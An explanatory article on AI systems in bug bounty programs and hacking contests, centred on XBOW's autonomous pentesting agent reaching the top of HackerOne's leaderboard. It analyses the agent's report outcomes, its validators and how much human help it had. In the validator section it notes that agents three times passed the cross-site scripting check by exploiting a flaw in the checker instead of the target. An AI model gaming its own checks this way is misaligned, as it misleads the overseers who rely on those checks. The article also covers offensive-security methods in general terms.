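# AI systems in live hacking competitions and public bug bounty programs

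## How bug bounties, hacking contests and security advisories work

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the software's security rules should prevent, such as reading another customer's files. Outsiders report many vulnerabilities to software makers. Some makers run a bug bounty program, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports. Others run a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), which accepts reports but doesn't pay for them. People who look for vulnerabilities also compete in hacking contests. When a flaw becomes public, the notice about it may name whoever found it.

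Leaderboards, contest results and public notices thus form a record of who finds vulnerabilities, and since 2025 AI systems have appeared in all of them. In that year XBOW, a system from a startup of the same name, led the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounty programs, as the news site CyberScoop reported in *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*

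### One report, from submission to outcome

A program's owner first publishes a scope, which lists the websites, apps and other assets that outsiders may test and how rewards apply to them. The owner can also list findings that the program will not accept, and HackerOne supplies a ready-made list. A researcher who finds a flaw within the scope submits a report explaining how to reproduce it and what harm it could do. The program then triages the report, which means deciding whether it is real, new and in scope. A valid report is one that the program accepts as a real, in-scope vulnerability.

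In programs that use HackerOne's triage service, the platform's analysts review reports first. According to HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, they remove duplicates and reports that show no security problem, then pass the rest to the program's security team. That team may repeat much of the work. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, part of the software company's staff handbook, GitLab's analysts verify the platform's validation, check the scope, calculate a severity score and copy the report into GitLab's tracker before marking it "triaged".

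"Triaged" means the program accepts that the flaw is real and still present, and intends to fix it. According to Salesforce's *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report*, the business software company pays at this stage, using the price table in force on the day of submission. If a team cannot reproduce a flaw, it asks the researcher for more information, and HackerOne closes the report as "informative" after 30 days without progress.

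Each closing state on HackerOne carries points that count towards the researcher's reputation score. The table combines the definitions in HackerOne's *Report States* with the more detailed scoring rules in its *Reputation*.

| Closing state | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The program has fixed the flaw | +7, awarded at triage |
| Duplicate | Someone had already reported the flaw, or the program already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5 |
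| Informative | The information is correct but calls for no action, for example because the asset is out of scope or the owner accepts the risk | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible security problem | −5 |
| Spam | The report is incomprehensible, abusive or an advertisement | −10 |

A duplicate report earns 2 points if the original led to a fix and was not yet public. It earns nothing if the program had already fixed the flaw when the duplicate arrived, and it loses 5 points if the original was already public or was not applicable. Intigriti, another bounty platform, lists much the same outcomes in its *Submission states & close reasons*.

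These categories make a "success rate" ambiguous. Suppose a researcher files 100 reports, and the program marks 40 as resolved, 30 as duplicates of real flaws, 20 as informative and 10 as not applicable. The program accepted 40% as new vulnerabilities, but at least 70% described real flaws.

### Reputation, signal and impact

HackerOne introduced reputation to cope with bad reports. In HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, a post last edited in 2015, the company put the average share of valid reports in its programs at 19%, and at 6% in the worst cases. An account starts with 100 points and cannot fall below zero. A valid report adds 7 points, and a bounty adds more, depending on how it compares with the other bounties that the same program has paid:

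- 50 points if it is at least one standard deviation above the program's mean
- 25 points if it is above the mean by less than that
- 15 points if it lies between the mean and one standard deviation below it
- 10 points if it is lower still

In a HackerOne program whose bounties average $1,000 with a standard deviation of $400, a report that earns $1,400 brings a total of 57 reputation points, and one that earns $500 brings 17. Four of the smaller reports bring 68 points, so a researcher who submits many of them can overtake someone who finds one severe flaw. Points are also a poor measure of money earned, because each bounty is compared with the program's own average. A bounty that counts as severe at a small company may be trivial at a large one. HackerOne awards no reputation for reports to the channels it calls Essential VDPs.

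HackerOne later conceded in *Expanding Reputation* that the score sometimes obscured quality, and it added two averages. Signal is the average number of points per report, counting only the points for validity, on a scale from −10 to 7. Impact is the average number of points per bounty, from 0 to 50, so it tracks severity. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* compares two imaginary researchers, Alice and Bob, with 141 reputation points each. Alice has a signal of 4.6 and an impact of 15.83, while Bob has 2.09 and 9.5, so Alice's reports are more often valid and her valid ones tend to be more severe.

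HackerOne leaves duplicates and informative reports out of the Signal average, so someone with ten resolved reports and ninety informative ones still has a perfect 7. Programs still use the score to restrict who can submit reports. Node.js, an open-source project for running JavaScript outside the browser, requires a Signal of at least 1.0 in its *HackerOne Signal Requirement*, but lets newcomers send a limited number of reports. A researcher whose reports split evenly between resolved and not applicable would just pass, since the average of 7 and −5 is 1.

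After XBOW's rise, HackerOne began to list individuals separately from companies and other groups on its leaderboard. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* describes this as a split between individual researchers and "AI-powered collectives". Under HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts*, a company now has one labelled account, one reputation and one leaderboard entry, however many people and machines it uses.

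### Capture-the-flag contests and contests on real products

In a capture the flag (CTF) contest, teams break into prepared systems to obtain hidden strings, called flags. In the most common format, named after the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, organisers write a set of separate challenges. Each team works through them in roughly any order and cannot interfere with the others. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists the usual categories, including attacks on web pages, attacks on running programs, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography and forensics.

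Teams submit each flag to an automatic scoring system, so no judges are needed. A challenge may have a fixed value, lose value over time, or end up worth more if few teams solve it. The last method estimates difficulty from the number of solvers, so the points for a solution depend on who else entered. The format suits AI systems particularly well because a flag is either right or wrong, and an invented solution scores nothing.

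Attack-and-defence contests are closer to real conflict. Teams receive servers running vulnerable services and have to break into their opponents' machines while repairing their own. Organisers typically award points at regular intervals, such as every minute, for each server a team controls. A service must usually stay available to earn points, which stops teams from switching it off. A much stronger team can shut the others out early, so the final scores may exaggerate the gap between them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged a contest of this type between fully automated systems in 2016. *CTF for education* (2026) divides contests into four types (attack-based, defence-based, Jeopardy and game-like), but most published AI results fit the two main formats.

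In contests on real products, entrants look for unknown vulnerabilities in software that people use, rather than in systems prepared for the contest. Janse van Rensburg and Baker liken these events to bug bounty programs with a time limit. The difference matters for judging an AI system because a contestant facing a real browser or phone may be searching for a flaw that does not exist, whereas a CTF author has put a flaw in the challenge and normally knows that it can be solved.

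### CVE records and advisories

Once a vulnerability is public, defenders need a common name for it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each disclosed vulnerability a unique number and lists it in a public catalogue of CVE records. The program delegates the numbering to organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities. Many are software makers; others are open-source projects, research groups, government response teams and bounty platforms, including HackerOne, as its *CVE Requests* explains.

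The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the authority closest to the product, often its maker, the first opportunity to assign a number to a flaw. If that authority refuses or does not respond for 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is real and can direct another authority to number it. MITRE, a US non-profit, is an assigner of last resort, typically for products whose makers have no authority of their own.

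Anyone who counts CVE numbers inherits several choices made in these rules:

- Two flaws should get separate numbers if developers can fix them independently. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one number.
- An authority needs "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, which is a looser test than a working demonstration. If it still cannot decide, it should assign a number anyway.
- Authorities may not number flaws that someone planted for education or research. This rules out the typical CTF challenge.
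- An authority may not number a flaw that nobody is going to disclose. A company that quietly repairs its own website after a bounty report therefore leaves no trace in the catalogue.
- A research organisation can become an authority for its own discoveries in products that no other authority covers, and so number its own findings.

A security advisory is a fuller public notice in which a software maker or maintainer (the person or team responsible for an open-source project) describes a vulnerability and its fix. Many open-source projects publish theirs on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Under the procedure in GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, maintainers draft the advisory in private, work on the fix with the reporter and publish when it is ready. They can ask GitHub for a CVE number, and GitHub usually reviews the request within 72 hours. An advisory can also appear without a number,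 so the number of advisories will differ from the number of CVE records.

The CVE Program's record format has an optional credits field, which holds a name in free text and, optionally, a role such as "finder", "reporter", "analyst" or "tool". GitHub adopted the same roles, which it announced in *Security advisories now have multiple types of credits* (2023). On GitHub, the maintainer proposes the credit, and the person has to accept it before it becomes visible, according to *Creating a security advisory*. None of the roles records how much of the work an AI system did, so a researcher who relied heavily on one can appear as "finder" with no tool credited.

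The credits field in CVE records is often empty. *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records* (Syed, 2026) examined all 4,889 CVE records published in a two-week window and found credits in 2,294 of them (46.9%). None of the records assigned by GitHub (570), Microsoft (438) or the Linux project (416) included a credit. Syed also checked 238 of the GitHub records whose advisories publicly credit someone, and the credit was missing from all 238 CVE records. The Linux kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) replied on the same mailing list that most authorities leave the field blank, partly because people squabble over who deserves credit.

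### Severity scores

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The basic score reflects features of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how badly an attack would damage secrecy, integrity or availability. In the current versions, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that CVSS does not measure risk. The basic score does not reflect how many people run the software or whether anyone is attacking it.

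The score also depends on who assigns it. When a software maker withholds the details, NVD staff assume the worst, and a flaw with no published details at all gets a 10. The database used to score every record itself, which gave a second opinion on the assigner's figure. It stopped doing so routinely in April 2026, when NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs it, reported that CVE submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. For many newer records the only score comes from the authority that assigned the number. Bounty payments need not follow CVSS either. GitHub relies on its own severity guidelines, and at least two of its security engineers agree on the amount, according to GitHub's *How is the bounty reward determined?*

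### Where people can help an AI system

None of these records shows how much of a result an AI system achieved alone. People can contribute at five points:

1. Choosing the target. Someone picks the program, product or challenge, and may supply login details. XBOW's staff gave their system a web address to start from and built software to rank promising targets, CyberScoop reported.
2. Building the tooling. Engineers write the standing instructions, connect the model to browsers and other programs, and often build a validator, an automated check that confirms a suspected vulnerability before anyone reports it.
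3. Steering the run. A person may watch the work, suggest the next step or call off a line of attack that is going nowhere.
4. Checking the output. Someone reproduces the finding and discards false alarms. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that people did this for every finding because HackerOne requires it of AI reports.
5. Writing the report. A person may write up a flaw that a machine found, or the reverse: HackerOne offers researchers an AI assistant for drafting reports.

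An autonomous result is one an AI system reached without human steering between the choice of target and the finished finding. A result can be called autonomous however much people did at the other four points. In AI-assisted work, a person or team uses AI tools and steers them along the way. The distinction affects cost as well as credit, because an hour of expert checking per finding limits how far a system can scale, even if nobody intervenes during the run.

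### What each kind of record can measure

Bug bounty records show that the owner of real software accepted a report, often after trying to reproduce the flaw. They usually omit targets where a researcher found nothing, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate per target. A leaderboard position also depends on how much time and money the entrant spent.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) results allow the most direct comparison between AI systems and people, since everyone attempts the same challenges in the same period. They cannot show how a system would perform on a large product that may have no flaw to find. Two entrants with equal scores may also have very different team sizes and computing budgets.

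Contests on real products test whether an entrant can break software that its makers have tried to secure. Each event produces only a few results, and entrants who prepare beforehand may have worked for months on an attack that takes minutes on stage.

CVE records and advisories are public and describe specific flaws, with the affected versions and usually a fix. Searching them for AI credits will miss any finding that involved AI if its credit is blank or names only a person. A credit that names an AI system shows that the system took part, but other evidence is needed to determine how much of the work it did.

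## XBOW at the top of the HackerOne leaderboard in 2025

XBOW makes an AI system for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's software, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Oege de Moor, the creator of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, founded the company in January 2024, according to an XBOW funding announcement (2026). In June 2025 its system took first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. HackerOne ranked entrants by reputation, its points score for accepted reports, so XBOW had not necessarily earned the most money or found the most serious flaws.

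### From benchmarks to first place

XBOW started with prepared web challenges. In July 2024 it announced that its system could solve 75% of them, according to the dated list of posts on its website.

A month later XBOW published a comparison of its system with human testers. It had asked penetration testing firms to write 104 new challenges, each with a hidden flag, so that the answers could not be found through a web search or in a model's training data. Five professional testers had 40 hours to work on them. The most experienced, Federico Muttis, solved 85%, the runner-up solved 59%, and the five together solved 87.5%. XBOW's system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes and without human intervention, but Muttis did better on the hardest challenges.

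XBOW paid for and ran this test itself, and every challenge contained a deliberately planted flaw. The two times are also hard to compare, because forty hours was the time allowed, and a system that works on many challenges at once can finish within minutes while using a lot of computing power.

*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a talk by an XBOW researcher at the Black Hat security conference, describes how the company next tested its system on real open-source software. XBOW listed about 25 million repositories on Docker Hub, a site where developers share packaged software, and ranked them by how closely they resembled realistic web applications. It then attacked each selected package 100 times for each of four groups of flaws. By August 2025 the company had reported 174 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had CVE numbers. About 650 more findings had not yet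 been reported because finding maintainers and sending them reports had proved the hardest part to automate.

In those tests the system could read the source code. On HackerOne it had to attack running websites from outside, as most bounty hunters do. In a February 2025 post, *Welcome, Hackbots*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins quoted XBOW as saying it had submitted 65 reports since the previous September, 20 of them critical, and ranked 11th in the US.

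XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* announced on June 24, 2025 that XBOW ranked first on HackerOne's US leaderboard. The company announced $75 million in new funding the same day. HackerOne confirmed the ranking. Prins wrote in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that XBOW had reached the top of the US leaderboard "measured by reputation".

In August, XBOW also claimed first place worldwide. Nico Waisman, the company's head of security, wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that the system had just reached the top of the global ranking for the second quarter, although that quarter had ended on June 30. He did not specify whether the ranking still mixed companies with individuals, which HackerOne was separating at about that time.

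The same post announced that XBOW would stop pursuing the ranking. Waisman considered the company's founding question, whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one, "decisively answered". XBOW would focus on testing customers' software before release and keep using HackerOne to try experimental features. Tests for private customers rarely produce public records, so most of the public evidence about XBOW's performance dates from before this decision.

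### How the system chose targets and found flaws

HackerOne's programs cover hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than a startup could attack thoroughly. XBOW therefore built software to select targets for its system.

Many program owners write their scopes and policies as ordinary prose, so the company began by using language models to extract the rules, then corrected some of the results by hand. This did not always work, and one program removed XBOW because its policy did not allow automatic scanners.

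The software then expanded the listed web domains into their subdomains and scored each site. According to XBOW, the score took account of:

- the site's appearance
- any firewall or other protection in front of it
- its response codes and redirects
- login forms
- the number of pages and functions that an outsider could reach
- the technologies it ran on

XBOW did not publish the weight of each feature, but it said the aim was to get the best return on its investment. Its results therefore come from targets that looked promising, so they don't measure how often the system would find a flaw in a randomly chosen website.

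Large companies often run many near-identical copies of a site, such as test versions, and a flaw in one copy is likely to exist in the others. XBOW grouped these copies so it could use its computing power on distinct sites. It identified them with two kinds of fingerprint. SimHash turns a page's content into a short code, and similar pages get similar codes. The second kind does the same for a screenshot, which catches sites that look alike even if their underlying text differs.

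*We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how XBOW then searches for vulnerabilities. A coordinating program splits each assessment into hundreds of narrow tasks and gives each one to a short-lived agent, a language model that can run tools and act on the results. Each agent starts afresh, so one agent's mistake does not mislead the others, and another can try a different route. De Moor told CyberScoop that each task had a time limit. If a task needed more than 100 attempts, engineers took that as a sign that the system needed adjusting.

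#### Validators

An agent's claim to have found a flaw is weak evidence, which Dolan-Gavitt explained with a medical example. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick would test positive, but so would 9,999 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Vulnerabilities are also rare among the places where one might exist, so even a model that is usually right would produce mostly false alarms.

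XBOW's answer was to use validators. The agent has to supply a specified kind of evidence, and a separate program tests it. Dolan-Gavitt recommended ordinary code for the validators because language models could not yet be trusted to check their own findings, but XBOW mentioned in its June account that some validators used a language model.

The most reliable check is to plant a secret string where no outsider should be able to read it. An agent that returns the string must have got past the defences. XBOW could do this with the Docker Hub software because it ran its own copies. It could not plant files on the servers of companies on HackerOne, so it needed checks that work from outside.

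Cross-site scripting flaws let an attacker make a website run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. They suit such checks well because a validator can open the page in an automated browser and see whether the code runs. Dolan-Gavitt also listed open redirects, which send visitors from a trusted site to one an attacker chooses, and cache poisoning, which corrupts the stored copy of a page that other visitors receive. External checks for flaws that expose server files or databases let through somewhat more false positives. He considered it inherently difficult to automatically validate flaws in an application's business rules or in the separation between users' records.

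The choice of validators thus affected which flaws XBOW could report in large numbers. The validators also left two sources of error. Three times, an agent passed the cross-site scripting check by exploiting an oversight in the checking code instead of a flaw in the target. A validator can also correctly confirm behaviour that the owner intended. For example, many home storage devices deliberately let users read any file on the device.

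#### Human review

XBOW's security team reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne's rules required. In the February 2025 post that set out those rules, Prins wrote that AI systems must not yet operate "in a fully autonomous manner". Human experts had to investigate and confirm each potential vulnerability, and the operator was responsible for the system's conduct.

De Moor put the false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. XBOW's June account does not give the number of findings reviewers discarded or the hours they spent. HackerOne's verdicts therefore measure the combined accuracy of the system and its reviewers, and the system's own accuracy is unknown.

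### The ledger of about 1,060 reports

XBOW published a breakdown of its HackerOne reports in June 2025. It gave the total as "nearly 1,060", but the categories add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports | Share of 1,044 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12.5% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29.0% |
| New | 33 | 3.2% |
| Pending review | 125 | 12.0% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 19.9% |
| Informative | 209 | 20.0% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% |

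Resolved and triaged reports are the ones that programs had accepted as new, real vulnerabilities. There were 433 of them. The resulting success rate depends on what else goes into the calculation:

| Method | Calculation | Valid share |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 433 of 1,044 | 41.5% |
| Without new and pending reports | 433 of 886 | 48.9% |
| Without new and pending reports or duplicates | 433 of 678 | 63.9% |
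| Without new and pending reports, counting duplicates as real flaws | 641 of 886 | 72.3% |

The second row is the fairest measure of what program owners gained, since they learn nothing new from a duplicate. The last row comes closer to measuring whether the system and its reviewers could recognise a real flaw, though it may be slightly too high because a few duplicates may repeat invalid reports. If programs had later accepted all 158 undecided reports, the valid share of all reports would have risen to 56.6%.

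All of these figures are well above the 19% average that HackerOne gave for its programs in 2015, but well below the 100% implied by XBOW's statement, in the same post as the ledger, that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners". At least 403 of the 1,044 reports do not fit that statement. Owners had not yet decided on 158 and had closed 209 as informative. Another 36 were not applicable, most of which XBOW's own staff had withdrawn.

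The company says that many of the informative reports described real flaws that a program's policy excluded. Defending this view on the forum Hacker News, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt wrote that all the reported vulnerabilities were real and came with executable proof. He said some programs rejected flaws in third-party products, even ones the program's owner hosted, and some refused whole classes of flaw, such as cache poisoning. He added that duplicates were unavoidable because a researcher cannot know what others have already reported.

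That defence is plausible for many of the rejected reports, but outsiders cannot check it because most of the reports are private. It also does not show that the reports met the programs' published rules, since a real flaw can still fall outside them. Reading those rules was the first step in XBOW's process.

Acceptance also varied greatly between programs. A participant in the Hacker News discussion found that XBOW had 22 valid reports out of 24 closed at Walt Disney, but only 3 out of 43 at AT&T. Others pointed out that Disney paid no bounties, and that AT&T, which paid up to $5,000, covered fewer sites and excluded more kinds of finding. The difference shows how much XBOW's overall success rate depended on which programs it chose, but two programs are too few to show that it did worse wherever bounties were paid.

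Other published totals are harder to reconcile with the ledger. XBOW's June post refers to "thousands of validated vulnerabilities". If that figure is correct, it must include findings beyond the 1,060 submissions. NYU, where Dolan-Gavitt teaches, reports 285 vulnerabilities in *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. That number doesn't match any line in the ledger and may cover a shorter period.

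#### Severity

XBOW also gave severity ratings for the 90 days before its June post. It attributed them to the program owners:

| Severity | Reports | Share of 885 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 54 | 6.1% |
| High | 242 | 27.3% |
| Medium | 524 | 59.2% |
| Low | 65 | 7.3% |

A third of the ratings were high or critical. However, the table covers 885 ratings, while programs had accepted only 433 reports over the account's whole life. At least 452 of the ratings must therefore belong to reports that were still undecided or that programs had closed as duplicates, informative or not applicable. The table describes what XBOW submitted, and the mix of severities among accepted vulnerabilities may have been quite different.

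About 85% of the reports in the ledger came from those 90 days, which shows how quickly the operation grew. The share of critical findings was much lower than in XBOW's first months on the platform, when the company counted 20 critical findings among 65 reports, or 31%. The company may have applied a different standard to the earlier figure, but a drop would not be surprising as the system went from a few dozen reports to hundreds.

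### How autonomous the run was

People contributed at the majority of the five points where they can help an AI system, although XBOW calls its system "fully autonomous" and wrote that it "requires no human input".

XBOW's staff influenced the choice of targets by deciding which types of flaw to pursue, correcting the extracted program rules and designing the scoring formula. They contributed even more to the tooling, with engineers writing the validators and reworking the system when tasks took too many attempts. According to Waisman, the team released each new capability on HackerOne and used the results to improve accuracy. He also recruited expert human hackers to teach the system their skills, according to the company's March 2026 funding announcement.

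According to XBOW, once the system had a target, it chose its own lines of attack, carried them out and produced a finding without human direction. That makes the discoveries autonomous in the usual sense, and no published evidence contradicts the company's account. XBOW has published records of some runs, but for most of the reports outsiders have to rely on what the company says.

People returned at the end to check every finding. XBOW has not said who wrote the reports or who handled questions from the programs' security teams.

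The company's claims have become stronger over time. In March 2026 Ziegler listed the 1,060 HackerOne submissions among several achievements and wrote that there was "No human in the loop for any of it". Later in the same article, he acknowledged that people reviewed the HackerOne findings before submission "for compliance", but said they took no part in discovery or exploitation. HackerOne had used the phrase "human-in-the-loop" for this kind of review. Ziegler also claimed "zero false positives", whereas the year before de Moor had given a range with an upper end of 10%.

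An autonomous system found the flaws, and a team of specialists chose its targets, maintained it and approved its results. This still took far less human work per finding than a manual search would have, but we can't calculate how much less without knowing how many hours the reviewers worked.

### Objections to the ranking

#### Points and money

XBOW acknowledged that most of the 303 triaged reports came from vulnerability disclosure programs, which pay nothing. Researchers who live on bounties have little reason to spend time on these programs, so XBOW probably faced weaker competition there.

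In 2026 a former security researcher looked up XBOW's HackerOne profile and put its total earnings at less than $40,000 since it opened the account in February 2024. That is under $93 for each of the 433 reports that programs had accepted by June 2025. The researcher was building a company in the same field and so had a commercial interest in the argument, but conceded that XBOW had never claimed to lead in earnings. De Moor had told CyberScoop in 2025 that the bounties did not cover the cost of running the system.

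The scoring rules show how an entrant can lead with modest earnings. A valid report brings 7 reputation points before any bounty. If all of XBOW's 433 accepted reports qualified, they brought 3,031 points. The most that a single report can bring is 57 points, which requires a bounty far above the program's average, so a researcher would need 54 such reports to match that total. (The leaderboard covers a shorter period than the ledger, and some unpaid programs award no reputation, so XBOW's actual score in the ranking will have been different.)

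#### Cross-site scripting

The same critic repeated a colleague's estimate that about 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting. The colleague had filtered the leaderboard by type of flaw while XBOW was on it. The estimate is second-hand and covers leaderboard points at one moment rather than the share of all reports.

XBOW has not published a breakdown of its HackerOne reports by vulnerability type. In the Hacker News discussion, Dolan-Gavitt agreed that there was "definitely a lot" of cross-site scripting, which he attributed to how common the flaw is. In his figures for the Docker Hub stage, the two main forms of cross-site scripting made up about 52% of the reported vulnerabilities. The share on HackerOne could well have been higher, because the planted strings that helped confirm other types of flaw were not available there.

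#### Depth

Some practitioners thought XBOW's findings were too simple to justify comparing it with top researchers. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US federal government, told CyberScoop that XBOW's profile mostly showed basic flaws that automation can find, which she called "surface material".

Prins also told CyberScoop that XBOW resembled hunters who make their living from many small bugs, and that its score of around 17 reflected a focus on low and medium severity. The score is presumably XBOW's Impact, its average points per bounty. XBOW would average 17 if, for example, four in five of its bounties were just below the program's mean bounty, earning 15 points each, and the fifth was just above it, earning 25. By this measure, XBOW's paid findings were fairly ordinary for the programs that paid for them. The score does not cover reports to unpaid programs.

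De Moor denied that the findings were basic and promised to publish more complex examples. On June 24, XBOW had begun publishing posts about individual discoveries. Its website lists nine published by the end of July, only two of which concerned cross-site scripting. Others described database injection, the reading of private files and a flaw that let an outsider run code on a server. In one case, which Ziegler later described as fully autonomous, the system took 48 steps to turn a low-severity flaw into access to a server's files.

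These examples are good evidence that the system could find and exploit complicated flaws without guidance. Because the company chose them as its favourites, they don't show how often the system did this. The severity ratings and the Impact score are better guides to a typical finding, and both suggest that most findings were of moderate importance.

### A separate ranking for companies

Several people CyberScoop interviewed objected to ranking a company's product against individuals. XBOW had investor funding and a staff of security and AI specialists, while most of its competitors worked alone.

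HackerOne accepted the objection. In his July review of AI activity on the platform, Prins announced that HackerOne was developing separate leaderboards for individuals and companies, much as it already separated bug bounty programs from VDPs. It made the change soon afterwards. Prins told CyberScoop that the reason was XBOW's resources: "it's a company, it's not just one person." He added that many individual hackers use AI too.

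The new arrangement therefore separates people from organisations, so an individual who relies on AI for almost everything can still appear among the individual researchers. In its announcement, HackerOne nevertheless presented the change as a way to distinguish human contributions from "bot-driven" ones, and said it wanted to make it easier for researchers to form collectives in future.

HackerOne introduced stricter rules for companies in 2026. According to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), written by the makers of a competing tool, HackerOne created a "Commercial Community Member" status for organisations that run automated systems on the platform. These organisations must meet a higher standard of conduct than individuals and declare which reports an AI agent generated.

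XBOW's current position is less clear than it was in 2025. Ziegler's March 2026 article put the number of HackerOne submissions at "over 1,060", almost the same figure the company had published nine months earlier. Ziegler also reported that adding OpenAI's GPT-5 model had more than doubled the system's performance on benchmarks and real targets, so the 2025 results probably understate what later versions can do. In March 2026 XBOW raised $120 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion, and in the announcement de Moor again cited the HackerOne ranking as proof that AI could work like a hacker.

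The former security researcher who had looked up XBOW's earnings wrote in 2026 that XBOW was still submitting reports, but that mostly the same freelancers as before led the rankings, many of them now using AI themselves. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, HackerOne's head of operations (Lee, 2026) dates the start of large-scale AI-driven reporting on the platform to February 2026, about eight months after XBOW first led the US leaderboard.

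## What bug bounty platforms record about AI-assisted reports

Bounty platforms publish how many reports they accept and how much they pay, but rarely how many reports came from AI. HackerOne's 2025 annual report did give a figure for autonomous agents, which had submitted over 560 valid reports, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the 'bionic hacker'*. That is less than 1% of the roughly 84,900 valid reports that HackerOne's *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* lists for the year to June 2025. Programs had accepted 433 reports from the company XBOW by then, so it may have produced most of the 560.

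In his history of the platform, Lee nevertheless calls January 2026 the "human-only submission era". The label can only mean that AI had not yet noticeably changed the total volume of submissions. Most of the evidence for 2026 is indirect and comes from changes in platform totals since February and surveys of researchers.

### Volume and valid share

In April 2026 HackerOne announced that submissions had grown by 76% in a year and reached a record in March. By Lee's figures, the third quarter of 2026 was the busiest on record, 130% above the same quarter of 2025 and 22% above the second quarter. Submissions rose more in public programs than in private ones. Programs that cover open-source code received even more reports, partly because several researchers ran AI scanners on the same code and filed duplicates.

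Readers can infer little about skill from a rise in submissions unless they know what share of the reports is valid. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports a month and accepts 250, and AI tools then double the number of reports. If 25% are still valid, the platform accepts 500, but if the share falls to 12.5%, it accepts 250, as before. Even 500 accepted reports might not reflect greater skill, because twice as many people working at the old standard would produce the same result. The average can also hide opposite trends. If experienced researchers raised their valid share to 40% while newcomers who filed just as many reports managed 10%, the overall share would still be 25%.

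HackerOne announced in April that about 25% of findings were "confirmed exploitable", a rate that had held steady despite the surge, and that 32% of vulnerabilities were high or critical, up from between 26% and 28%. In 2025, 41.5% of all XBOW's reports were valid, but the two figures may be based on different tests of validity. HackerOne also used the announcement to advertise a new service that helps customers cope with AI-discovered vulnerabilities.

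The steady rate is hard to reconcile with HackerOne's annual totals. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026, only about 9% more than the year before. If submissions had been flat in the second half of 2025 and 76% higher in the first half of 2026, a constant valid share would have produced roughly 117,000 valid reports. Some reports were probably still awaiting a verdict at the end of June, and "confirmed exploitable" may not mean the same as "valid". If these don't explain the gap, the valid share fell. Lee wrote in November that the ratio of good reports to bad was improving, but gave no figure.

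Bugcrowd, a rival platform, reported in March 2026 that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. A queue can grow much faster than submissions, so this does not establish the more than fourfold rise in submissions that Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reported. If a team has 300 reports waiting and normally receives and clears 1,000 a week, a rise in submissions of about a third, to 1,334 a week, will lengthen its queue by 334% in three weeks. Bugcrowd said many of the new reports had thin evidence and templated text, but it did not say what share were valid.

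Bugcrowd traced some of the accounts behind these reports to novices who had not checked what their AI tools produced, and others to automated pipelines that sent nearly identical reports in bulk. It also linked a number of accounts to security companies that sent low-detail reports from several accounts and appeared to be using each acceptance or rejection to train AI systems. Such a company can benefit even from a rejected report, so its submissions are a particularly poor guide to what its system can do.

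### Payouts

The two largest sets of annual figures, from HackerOne and Microsoft, cover the same months. HackerOne's figures are totals for all its programs, and Microsoft's are for its own bounty program.

| Measure | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, valid reports | about 84,900 | 92,194 | +9% |
| HackerOne, payouts | $81 million | $89.1 million | +10% |
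| Microsoft, eligible reports | 1,469 | 2,531 | +72% |
| Microsoft, researchers paid | 344 | 562 | +63% |
| Microsoft, payouts | $17 million | over $20 million | about +18% |

HackerOne's growth came late in the year. Its chief executive, Sprague (2026), wrote in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that payouts were more than $47 million in the first half of 2026. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, she said this was 26% more than in the first half of 2025 and that growth had accelerated in the third quarter. Subtracting the first-half payouts from the annual totals leaves about $42 million for the second half of 2025 and $44 million for the second half of 2024. If all the figures use the same definition, payouts fell slightly before the AI surge and rose only after it began.

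That timing is consistent with AI having an effect, but programs were also giving researchers more to attack. Sprague told Zorz that the number of programs with AI products in scope had doubled in two years. Valid "AI vulnerability reports" rose by 222% over the same period. These are reports of flaws in AI products, whether a person or an AI system found them.

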